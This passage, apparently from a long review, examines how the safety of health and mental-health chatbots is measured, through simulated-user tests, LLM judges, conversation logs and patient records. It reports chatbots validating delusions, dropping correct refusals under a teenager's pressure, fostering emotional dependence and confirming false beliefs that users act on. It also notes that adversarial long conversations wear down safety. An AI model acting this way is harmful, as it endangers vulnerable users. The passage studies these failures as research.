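
All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) follows up on the trial with newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It argues that most medical tests begin too late, with a case that is already organized, whereas a patient begins with a vague complaint and perhaps a bad plan. It therefore tests whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan and judges urgency sensibly when it lacks information. But it does not repeat the trial with human users, so it cannot show whether people would answer the questions or follow the advice.

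A rough calculation suggests that asking better questions might not be enough. In the Oxford trial, participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. If that ratio stayed the same, and a newer model asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, about 48% of participants would name one. That is roughly the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot. To do better, the model would also have to make its best suggestion stand out.

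### Simulated users in distress

Researchers who test chatbots for mental-health risks have moved towards longer conversations, partly because some argue that a person can deteriorate even when no single message is unsafe. An early example, psychosis-bench (2025), simulates 12-turn conversations to test whether a model reinforces delusions or enables harm. Three tests from 2026 extend this approach in different ways.

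*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that varies the user's vulnerability and what the user wants from the chatbot. Mock and colleagues vary how a teenager reacts to the chatbot's answers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general assistants when a user is in a suicidal crisis.

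| | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Mock and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 profiles, combining five vulnerabilities with six aims | Teenagers in 983 variants of 106 scenarios | Six people, each at two stages of a crisis |
| Conversations | 810, up to 10 exchanges each | 32,555, up to 20 exchanges each | 960, 20 exchanges each |
| Chatbots | Nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 | Character.AI, Replika, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 |
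| Who played the user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemma 3 27B |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.4 |

The vulnerabilities in SIM-VAIL are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The users' aims include getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky and coming to depend on the chatbot. The judge scored the chatbot's concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores were highest when the user was prone to psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02), GPT-5 came next (3.02) and Grok 4 had the highest.

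Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute much of the risk to behaviour that would help most people. Validation is usually kind, for example, but it can strengthen the beliefs of someone who thinks that strangers are sending them signals. If they are right, a chatbot could score well with average users and still be dangerous for a few.

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL tried to make the chatbot fail, and each conversation ended once they judged that they had succeeded. The scores therefore show what a vulnerable person could encounter, but not how often vulnerable people do encounter it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) has the same limitation. In that study, a simulated user kept pressing three openly available models for harmful information. An automatic classifier rated the models' answers safe 85–100% of the time at first, but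 only 15–44% of the time after about 50 exchanges.

### When a teenager pushes back

Mock and colleagues ran each conversation to a decision point, such as a refusal by the chatbot, then made copies in which the teenager reacted differently. In one copy the teenager might accept the refusal, and in another keep asking, using emotional pressure. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later differences come from the teenager's reaction or from chance.

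They also ran every conversation with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should put the teenager's safety first. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back.

| Failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosing a mental illness | 11.8 | 9.9 |
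| Giving advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosing a physical illness | 7.3 | 4.5 |

A chatbot that correctly refuses to diagnose a 15-year-old may give a diagnosis when the teenager insists, and a test that stopped at the refusal would record a pass. When users turned down help from other people, chatbots were 17.6 points more likely to fail on emotional dependence without the instruction, and 1.6 points more likely with it.

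Overall, the instruction to put safety first reduced the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. It worked well against behaviour that it explicitly discouraged, such as fostering emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. But it did not make chatbots better at noticing indirect signs of suicide risk, and they still failed to respond properly in 52% of the cases where these signs arose.

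The overall failure rates are easy to misread. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and there were about nine versions on average. A chatbot that failed at random in just 6% of conversations would fail in about 43% of scenarios with nine versions:

1 − 0.94⁹ ≈ 0.43

Actual failures were not random, and they were more common than in the example. In the conversations used to compare accepting help with declining it, chatbots failed 20–24% of the time without the instruction. But the example still shows that 43.3% is not the chance that a teenager's next conversation will go wrong.

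### Recognition and warmth in a crisis

Liao and colleagues tested products through the same interfaces the public uses. Many other tests, including psychosis-bench, query the model directly, so they don't measure the effects of an app's own instructions. The Character.AI tests used three characters: a best friend, a bully and a therapist. The simulated users were either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. The judge recorded whether the chatbot recognised the danger and whether it behaved harmfully, for example by confirming the user's hopelessness or taking the place of professional care.

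| Chatbot | Conversations in which it fully recognised the danger | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 44–58% | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the danger about equally often, but Grok was about eight times as likely to respond harmfully repeatedly. A test that scored only recognition would have given them similar scores. Mock and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The judge failed 66% of replies when the model noticed no risk, 58% when it noticed a risk but did not plan everything the rubric required, and only 14% when it noticed the risk and planned all the required steps.

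Warmth was no better as a guide. With users who had suicidal thoughts, the companion apps showed non-judgemental listening nearly seven times per conversation, more than half as often as the general assistants did. But they were far less likely to refer the user to crisis support (5.4% against 82.9%).

The apps also did worse as the danger grew. Replika averaged 6 flags for harm per conversation with users who were thinking about suicide and 18 with those who were planning it, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may have been more sensitive when the crisis was explicit. That could explain part of Replika's rise, but it would make GPT-5.5's improvement more convincing.

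### Safe for which user?

A woman who looks after her elderly father might ask a chatbot which painkiller is best for a sore back. An answer that would suit most adults could be dangerous for her father if his kidneys are failing. A judge who saw only this exchange would probably rate the answer as safe.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much an answer's safety depends on who receives it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, without any personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of possible users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each profile.

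The same answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, but only about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for the most vulnerable. The difference came entirely from what the judge was told about the user.

In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five details about the user's situation to each question. This did not close the gap, whether they chose the details that people said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals thought most relevant to safety. This fits the Oxford trial, in which participants left out important symptoms even though the symptoms were written down in front of them.

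The researchers did not formally check the judge's scores against human ones. Details of a user's debts and illnesses may also lead the judge to rate advice as more dangerous than it is, so the two-point drop could be too large. The drop also does not measure how many vulnerable people come to harm. But the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, whatever the size of the drop.

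### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Nearly all of these results depend on the judge. Mock and colleagues report that theirs matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of 612 cases, but most of those cases only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. In the 58 cases where researchers could compare marks for the chatbot's behaviour, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If the criterion was irrelevant in all the other cases, a judge that always answered "does not apply" would have matched the clinicians about 90% of the time. The 0.66 is therefore the more useful figure, and it shows respectable but far from perfect agreement.

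Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the LLM judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange. The researchers conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. This is fair, but it partly reflects how little the clinicians agreed with each other. The practitioners in the child-safety interviews also agreed little. If experts cannot agree on which replies are concerning, a judge that matches their reliability does not settle which ones are. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes much of the random disagreement, but not any bias that the judge and the clinicians share.

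The judge in the crisis test had the weakest check. Six experts approved the rubric's definitions, but Liao and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's marks with experts' marks. This matters most for the safest chatbots. For both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the judge flagged at least one reply as harmful in nearly half of conversations. If it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply in about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰) of safe 20-reply conversations. Such errors could not easily produce the 12 or more flags per conversation that Grok and the companion apps averaged, so the large differences between chatbots are much more believable than the exact scores of the best ones.

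Judges also vary widely in quality. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, had 20 language models label each of 2,123 real Replika conversations as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. Accuracy ranged from 26% for a small Llama model to 86% for GPT-4o. Even good judges struggled to recognise manipulation and often flagged harmless conversations. One person set the correct labels and revised them after seeing the models' votes, which probably made the models look more accurate than they were. But the researchers chose many conversations on which models disagreed, so everyday conversations might be easier to judge.

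### In defence of tests

Tests can find hazards without exposing anyone to them. No ethics committee would let researchers encourage a person with psychosis to talk to a chatbot until it said something dangerous, but Weilnhammer and colleagues could simulate this hundreds of times. Trials with people are also slow. Bean and colleagues published their results about 16 months after they finished collecting data. A developer can repeat an automated test on every update. If OpenAI had run one for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it might not have released the update.

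Tests are also good for comparing models, because every model faces the same scenarios. On *DelusionEval*, where higher scores are worse, GPT-4o scored 36.7 for endorsing delusions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 1.2. A few errors by the judge are unlikely to explain gaps this large, but smaller gaps need more care. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced Anthropic's models with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.90. They point out that this was still the lowest score, but the other models' scores came from the Anthropic judge, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

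Finally, researchers can run a simulated conversation twice from the same point to see what a different reply would have changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, replaced that reply with a calmer one and continued the conversation. The chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concerning behaviour on average, and the difference remained five exchanges later. Developers can use this result to decide where to intervene, but it shows the effect on the chatbot's words, not on a person's state of mind.

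These are good reasons to run tests, and they are compatible with the Oxford results. A chatbot that tells someone with a brain bleed to lie down has a fault worth fixing, even if nobody knows how many people would follow the advice. But the absence of such faults does not prove that users will be safe. Clinicians found the simulated users in SIM-VAIL and the teenagers in SAFE-Teen mostly realistic, but realistic messages do not guarantee realistic results, and none of the three tests included a comparison with what happened to real users.

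### What a pass supports

If a chatbot passes a well-made test, its developer can claim that this version, with these settings, seldom gave answers the judge considered unsafe in scenarios like those in the test. The developer can also claim an improvement if the previous version did clearly worse on the same test with the same judge.

A chatbot with a perfect test score may still fail in many real conversations. If it fails none of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For 983 runs, this is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in every million similar conversations. The estimate assumes that the judge catches every failure and that real conversations resemble the test. If the developer trained the model on the test's scenarios, a pass is even weaker evidence about other conversations.

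A pass applies only to the product as tested. A single instruction cut the failure rate in SAFE-Teen by more than 40%, so a company that builds a companion app on a model cannot rely on the model's score without the app's instructions. A developer also cannot assume that a chatbot that passes a test in English, with adults, over 20 exchanges is safe for a teenager who has been talking to it in another language for months.

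To claim that a chatbot helps people make safer decisions, a developer needs a trial that compares people who use it with a control group that does not. Bean and colleagues recommend such trials before chatbots give medical advice to the public. They suggest starting with written scenarios, as they did, and moving to more realistic conditions once people using the chatbot do well. In their trial, people did not do well enough with any of the three chatbots to move beyond written scenarios.

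## Can rare harms be counted and traced to the chatbot?

Companies can roughly count the conversations in which a user seems to be in danger, but nobody yet knows how many people chatbots have seriously harmed. Companies seldom learn what happened to a user after the conversation, and the doctors who do find out rarely see what the chatbot wrote.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that none of the 2,302 people in the UK advice trial had gone into a psychiatric hospital by the follow-up. The risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the same limit that applies to a chatbot that fails none of *n* test runs. The 3 comes from the probability that all *n* people stay out of hospital, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each has a probability *p* of going in. The limit is the risk that makes this probability 5%:

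(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 2,302 people, that is about 0.13%. If 100 million people used the same chatbot in the same way, as many as 130,000 could end up in hospital without contradicting the trial.

Showing that a chatbot raises a rare risk takes far more people. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis without the chatbot and 2 in 10,000 have one with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of announcing one that does not exist. With those standards, the usual formula is:

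people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a doubling in the risk of a crisis from 0.01% to 0.02%, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group, and they would still be comparing only about 24 crises with 47. If the risk rose from 1% to 2% instead, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. Trials of the present size can therefore detect a doubling only in harms about a hundred times more common than these crises.

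A university could hardly recruit 470,000 people, but a large company already has that many users. OpenAI's chief executive has put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes, and 470,000 is less than 0.1% of that. OpenAI could easily give two versions of its model to groups of this size. But it could not see which users went into hospital, so it counts signs of danger in conversations instead.

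### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are dangerous, and that a detector flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would do this:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous conversations | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless conversations | 999 | 98,901 |

About 8% of the alarms are correct (90 of the 1,089). For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to raise no alarm on more than 99.9% of harmless conversations. One correct alarm in twelve may be good enough if an alarm only prompts the chatbot to mention a helpline, but not if it leads the company to call the police.

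Anyone who simply counted the alarms would conclude that 1.1% of conversations were dangerous, eleven times the true figure. Researchers can correct the count if they know how often the detector errs:

share dangerous = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

They have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, though. If they assumed it was 1% when it was really 1.1%, they would estimate that 0.21% of conversations were dangerous, about twice the true share. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and that small differences in measurement can change its reported figures significantly.

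### Three sets of conversation logs

The rates reported in recent studies of real conversations range from less than one in a thousand to more than one in five, mostly because the studies count different things. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) scored the answers that people in four countries had received to health questions.

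| | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | ChatGPT's own traffic in 2025 | 1.5 million with Claude, 12–19 December 2025 | 15,555 about health with ChatGPT, December 2022 to February 2026 |
| Unit | Users active in a week | Conversations | Conversations |
| What they counted | Possible signs of a crisis or of heavy attachment in what users wrote | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and signs that this had happened | At least one answer that an LLM judge scored 3 or lower on a 7-point safety scale |
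| Result | 0.07% psychosis or mania; 0.15% suicidal planning or intent; 0.15% emotional attachment | 0.076% severe potential; 0.048% signs of actual distortion | 21–26%, depending on the country |

With 800 million users, OpenAI's percentages imply that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people are in both groups. These figures count people who may be ill, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been just as ill without it, and some may have got useful help from it. The figures also leave out anyone in danger who gave no sign of it.

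A weekly share is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if different people did each week.

OpenAI also estimates that an update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its own standards in conversations about suicide by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. If each of the 1.2 million people got one answer in the relevant week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave 42,000 with a bad answer, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, and the clinicians who helped it judge answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

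Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring outcomes. In about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some had acted on that belief, for example by ending a relationship or confronting someone they thought was conspiring against them. In about 270 other conversations, users seemed to have taken actions that did not reflect their own values.

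The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. People who still believe a false story won't complain either, as their high ratings suggest. But the rates are a lower bound only if there are few false alarms, and wrongly flagging five in every 10,000 harmless conversations would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%. The researchers screened conversations in several stages, which makes that many errors less likely. They also report that over 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement.

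The figures also cannot show whether Claude turned a user's suspicion into a conviction or the user was already convinced. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own, so they could not check what the user had believed a month earlier.

### One health chat in five

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella got their conversations without any company's help by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and share their complete chat histories. Of these users, 754 had discussed health. The researchers used Kempermann and colleagues' scoring method, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge.

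In each country, a little over half of the people who discussed health received at least one high-risk answer. Questions about symptoms or existing conditions were much more likely to get one than requests for general information. For example, a chatbot advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

The judge then scored 5,657 of the conversations again, using a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe now counted as high-risk. Scores for fitness advice changed most, because a training plan that suits most adults can injure someone who has recently had surgery. Kempermann and colleagues had already found a similar effect, but with invented users rather than real ones.

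The headline figure depends partly on conversation length, because each conversation took the score of its worst answer and longer ones had more chances to fail. If 3% of answers were high-risk at random, about 22% of eight-answer conversations would count as high-risk. Ratings also got worse with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and the researchers suggest longer conversations and fewer refusals by newer models as possible reasons. They adjusted for the type of question and the country, but could not fully separate the model's effect from that of the period in which people used it.

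One author examined 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. This is some evidence that the judge is reliable, but finding a fault in a conversation the judge has already flagged is easier than deciding independently whether there is one. The sample is also limited to volunteers willing to share their histories for money, who in India and Pakistan were mostly young men.

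Above all, nobody knows what the users did. The parent may have ignored the advice, or a nurse may have screened the infant anyway. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they measured risk, not harm. Their study is good evidence that such users commonly receive hazardous health answers, but estimating injuries from the one-in-five rate would require knowing how often people follow these answers and how often they would otherwise have done something safer.

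### Searching patients' records

Psychiatrists can see outcomes that log studies miss. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 of the region's psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients, which two raters assessed. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have made matters worse for 38 patients, mostly through delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

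The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000 in the search and 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but neither figure measures the risk of using one. Most of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and staff had more reason to write about a chatbot when it seemed to be part of the problem.

The right denominator is the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody recorded. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25–50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health, but these surveys covered the general population or people who already used chatbots. Comparable estimates for patients are largely missing. If only one in ten of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 patients, and the notes would mention just over 2% of them.

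Østergaard concludes that the study found only a small fraction of cases, and he is probably right that staff missed many, since they could record only what patients told them. But finding more cases would not necessarily reveal more harm caused by chatbots. Some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway, and the researchers stress that they did not show causation. The number of notes describing harm rose over time, but Østergaard thinks this was partly because staff became more aware of chatbots.

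Fortune (2026) reports that the same records also contained 32 cases of seemingly helpful use, and the university describes patients using chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, in ways that "may be constructive". These records don't show that harm is only slightly more common than benefit, because doctors are more likely to record harm. A doctor is likely to write down that a patient stopped eating after following a chatbot's diet, but has much less reason to note that another patient enjoyed talking to a chatbot.

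A search for keywords can also pick up patients who have never used a chatbot. Someone may believe that an AI is controlling their television, for example, as earlier patients believed it of radio waves. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States separated such delusions from cases in which using a chatbot had worsened a patient's psychosis. They then sorted the second group by the part the chatbot had played:

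| Role | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy |
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas |
| Co-author | Helped develop a harmful story through repeated dialogue |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion |

If the chatbot was a catalyst, the person might have stayed well without it, but if it was only the object of a delusion, they might have had a similar delusion about something else. A doctor's note records how a patient seemed at an appointment, so it may be hard to tell from a few notes whether the first odd idea came before or after the first long conversation with the chatbot.

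### News reports, case reports and incident databases

Most cases known to the public come from newspapers. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles describing a crisis linked in time to chatbot use, but they covered only 36 separate cases. Newspapers can report one dramatic case many times, but they miss people who quietly lose their jobs and recover a month later.

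Later reviews can count the same people again. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* draws on 35 sources and, among them, summarises the same 36 media cases. Its numbered "cases" also include a letter about people with serious mental illness in general and a review of emotional dependence. Adding the totals from the two reviews would therefore not give a count of people.

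Incident databases have this problem too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is about the Aarhus study, so 38 patients count as one incident. An automatically generated explanation states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, although the Aarhus researchers said they had not shown a direct causal relationship. Such databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but the number of entries depends heavily on what journalists cover.

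Case reports by doctors are more careful, and a good one considers other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot agreed with their delusions. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, but not the main cause. A newspaper could have accurately reported that a chatbot encouraged a psychotic patient's delusions, and many readers would have concluded that it caused the psychosis.

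In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard puts case reports, written with the patient's consent, first among the research he wants. Case reports can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for and show in detail how it might work, but not how common it is. The many messages Østergaard has received since 2023, especially from users' relatives, don't show this either, because families have little reason to write to a psychiatrist about a chatbot that did no harm.

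Lawsuits provide details that the other sources lack. A court can order a company to hand over months of conversations, internal warnings and test results, and each side's lawyers look for mistakes in the other's account. But the two sides can still interpret the same log differently, as the Raine family and OpenAI did with Adam's conversations.

Lawsuits are also a selective record of harm, because relatives have to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot, and persuade a lawyer to take the case. They are unlikely to include people who live alone, whose families never unlock their phones, or who recover and want to forget the episode. A settlement, as in the Garcia case, can end the search for evidence before anyone has decided what caused the death. The number of suits is therefore a poor measure of whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous, since it may rise only because more families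 have heard they can sue.

### Coincidence and who uses chatbots

When hundreds of millions of people use a product, many will become seriously ill while using it. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that would be 160,000 people a year, or about 3,000 a week, and nearly all of them would have talked to it recently. The count alone therefore can't show whether the 36 cases in the newspapers are all coincidences or a small fraction of thousands of cases that ChatGPT caused and nobody noticed among so many others.

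*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" (a description, not an established diagnosis) can suggest how chatbots might worsen delusions but cannot establish that they do. Detailed transcripts can make the link more plausible. If a man first says his neighbours are spying on him after the chatbot has suggested it, and repeats its phrases to his doctor, the chatbot probably influenced at least the content of his delusion, though he might have become ill without it.

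Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem if people in distress seek out chatbots. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on crises. In a population of a million, 20,000 people are vulnerable and have a 1% chance of a crisis, while the rest have a 0.01% chance. Of the vulnerable people, 40% use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
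| Vulnerable people | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Other people | 196,000 | 784,000 |
| Expected crises | about 100 | about 198 |
| Crises per 10,000 people | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Heavy users have almost twice as many crises per head, although the chatbot caused none of them. Heavy use can also come before a crisis without having caused it. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk to anyone who will answer, which late at night may be a chatbot. Heavy use would then be an early symptom of the mania, even if it also made the mania worse.

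Selection can also hide harm. If a chatbot's users are mostly people with friends who recommend it and jobs that require it, they may have fewer crises than non-users even if the chatbot causes some.

Averted harms are the hardest to count because nothing happens. If a woman calls her doctor after talking to a chatbot and never has the crisis she was heading for, she does not appear in any hospital's records of crises. A review in Psychiatric Times (2025) was based on searches for terms such as "chatbot adverse events" and "AI therapy incidents". This is a sensible way to find harms, but it would find few people whom a chatbot had helped. Such reports can justify an investigation, but they cannot show whether a chatbot does more harm than good.

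### Comparison groups

To study rare illnesses, epidemiologists often start with people who have become ill. They might recruit patients with a first episode of psychosis and similar people without one, then compare how much each group used chatbots before the first symptoms. If 10% of the patients and 5% of the comparison group had been heavy users, about 430 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, making the study far cheaper than one that follows 470,000 people.

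The researchers would have to date the first symptoms carefully, or they would count chatbot use that the illness had caused. They would also need to compare people with similar histories, such as earlier depression or drug use, and could never be sure that they had allowed for everything. Exported chat histories would be more reliable than asking people to remember their chatbot use, since a patient who has read about "AI psychosis" may search their memory harder than a healthy volunteer.

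If the difference survived these checks, it would give a rough idea of how many cases to attribute to the chatbot:

share of heavy users' cases due to the chatbot = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If heavy use doubled the risk, half of the cases among heavy users would not have occurred without it. If it raised the risk by a fifth, the share would be about one in six. This calculation assumes that the chatbot prevents no cases, and it cannot show which patients would have stayed well without heavy use.

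Studying people at high risk also reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose that 20% of people recovering from psychosis relapse within a year, and 25% do so if they use a chatbot heavily. A trial would need about 1,100 people per group to detect this difference. Researchers could not ethically assign patients to heavy use, but they could test a way of reducing it. The doctors who reported the case of drug-induced psychosis suggest care plans that restrict access to chatbots during acute illness. A hospital could offer such a plan to a random half of suitable patients and compare relapse rates between the two halves. If the plan reduced relapses, that would be strong evidence that chatbot use had been making these patients worse, but little evidence about its effect on people without a history of psychosis.

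### Product changes as natural experiments

A company sometimes changes its chatbot for millions of people on a particular day. If crises then rise among its users but not among similar people who use something else, the change is a likely cause. Researchers can estimate its effect by subtracting one change from the other:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose that after a chatbot update, weekly emergency psychiatric visits rise from 20 to 26 per 100,000 users and from 20 to 22 per 100,000 non-users. The rise among non-users might reflect the time of year, so we subtract it from the rise among users, which gives an estimated effect of 4 extra visits a week per 100,000 users. This assumes that visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the update.

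OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering would have been an obvious candidate, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. If people develop delusions over weeks, even a very harmful update may not have caused many visits in that time.

A change over a longer period can be hard to interpret for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues studied rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Concerning patterns became more common over that time, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. But the increase was gradual, not a single jump at the release. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who rated it may have changed. As models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations about those, leaving personal ones as a larger share. The researchers could not tell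 which explanation was right.

The company could learn much more from such a change by releasing it to randomly chosen users first. Users with and without the change would then be alike on average. The earlier calculation shows that a large company has enough users to detect even a rise from 1 to 2 crises in 10,000, though it would still have to find out who had a crisis.

### Linking conversations to health records

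Morrin and colleagues want patients to be able to donate their chatbot transcripts to be linked to their health records, and Mitchell and colleagues call for collections of conversations paired with measures of what happens to the user. With such data, researchers could see whether a user's beliefs changed before or after the chatbot began to confirm them, whether the user had been ill before, and whether they later went into hospital. Researchers could also find people who had alarming conversations but came to no harm, whom doctors and journalists never hear about.

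Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have shown that part of this is practical. Their volunteers exported their chats with ChatGPT's export function, and a program on each volunteer's computer removed names and other personal details before the upload. But linking transcripts to patients would require keeping some identifying information. The researchers also warn that protecting people on the basis of their health history means reading and keeping more of that history.

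Sample size would again be a problem. If 2 in 10,000 people develop psychosis in a year, a study the size of theirs would take about four years, on average, to record its first case. Researchers would do better to invite everyone who arrives at psychiatric clinics to take part, along with a comparison group from the same towns. Some of the most important people would still be missing. A patient who believes that doctors are spying on him is unlikely to give them his chat history, and when someone has died, the family would have to decide whether to share it.

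### What companies have to disclose

In October 2025 the Psychiatric Times review said there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. OpenAI published its estimates later that month, but it did so voluntarily and warned that future figures might not be comparable. Legal duties to report are still few, and they mostly cover what companies do rather than what happens to their users.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to publish details of that procedure. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data on its website.

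This will be the first such series that a law requires, but the number will be hard to interpret. It counts referrals, so one person could account for fifty of them, and companies do not have to say how many users they have. It is also a poor guide to how many people in danger the chatbot missed. Suppose two companies each handle 100 million conversations, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and each wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the first company detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and the second detects 50%, the first would report about 1.09 million referrals and the second about 1.05 million. The figures would be almost the same, although the second company missed 50,000 dangerous conversations and the first missed 10,000.

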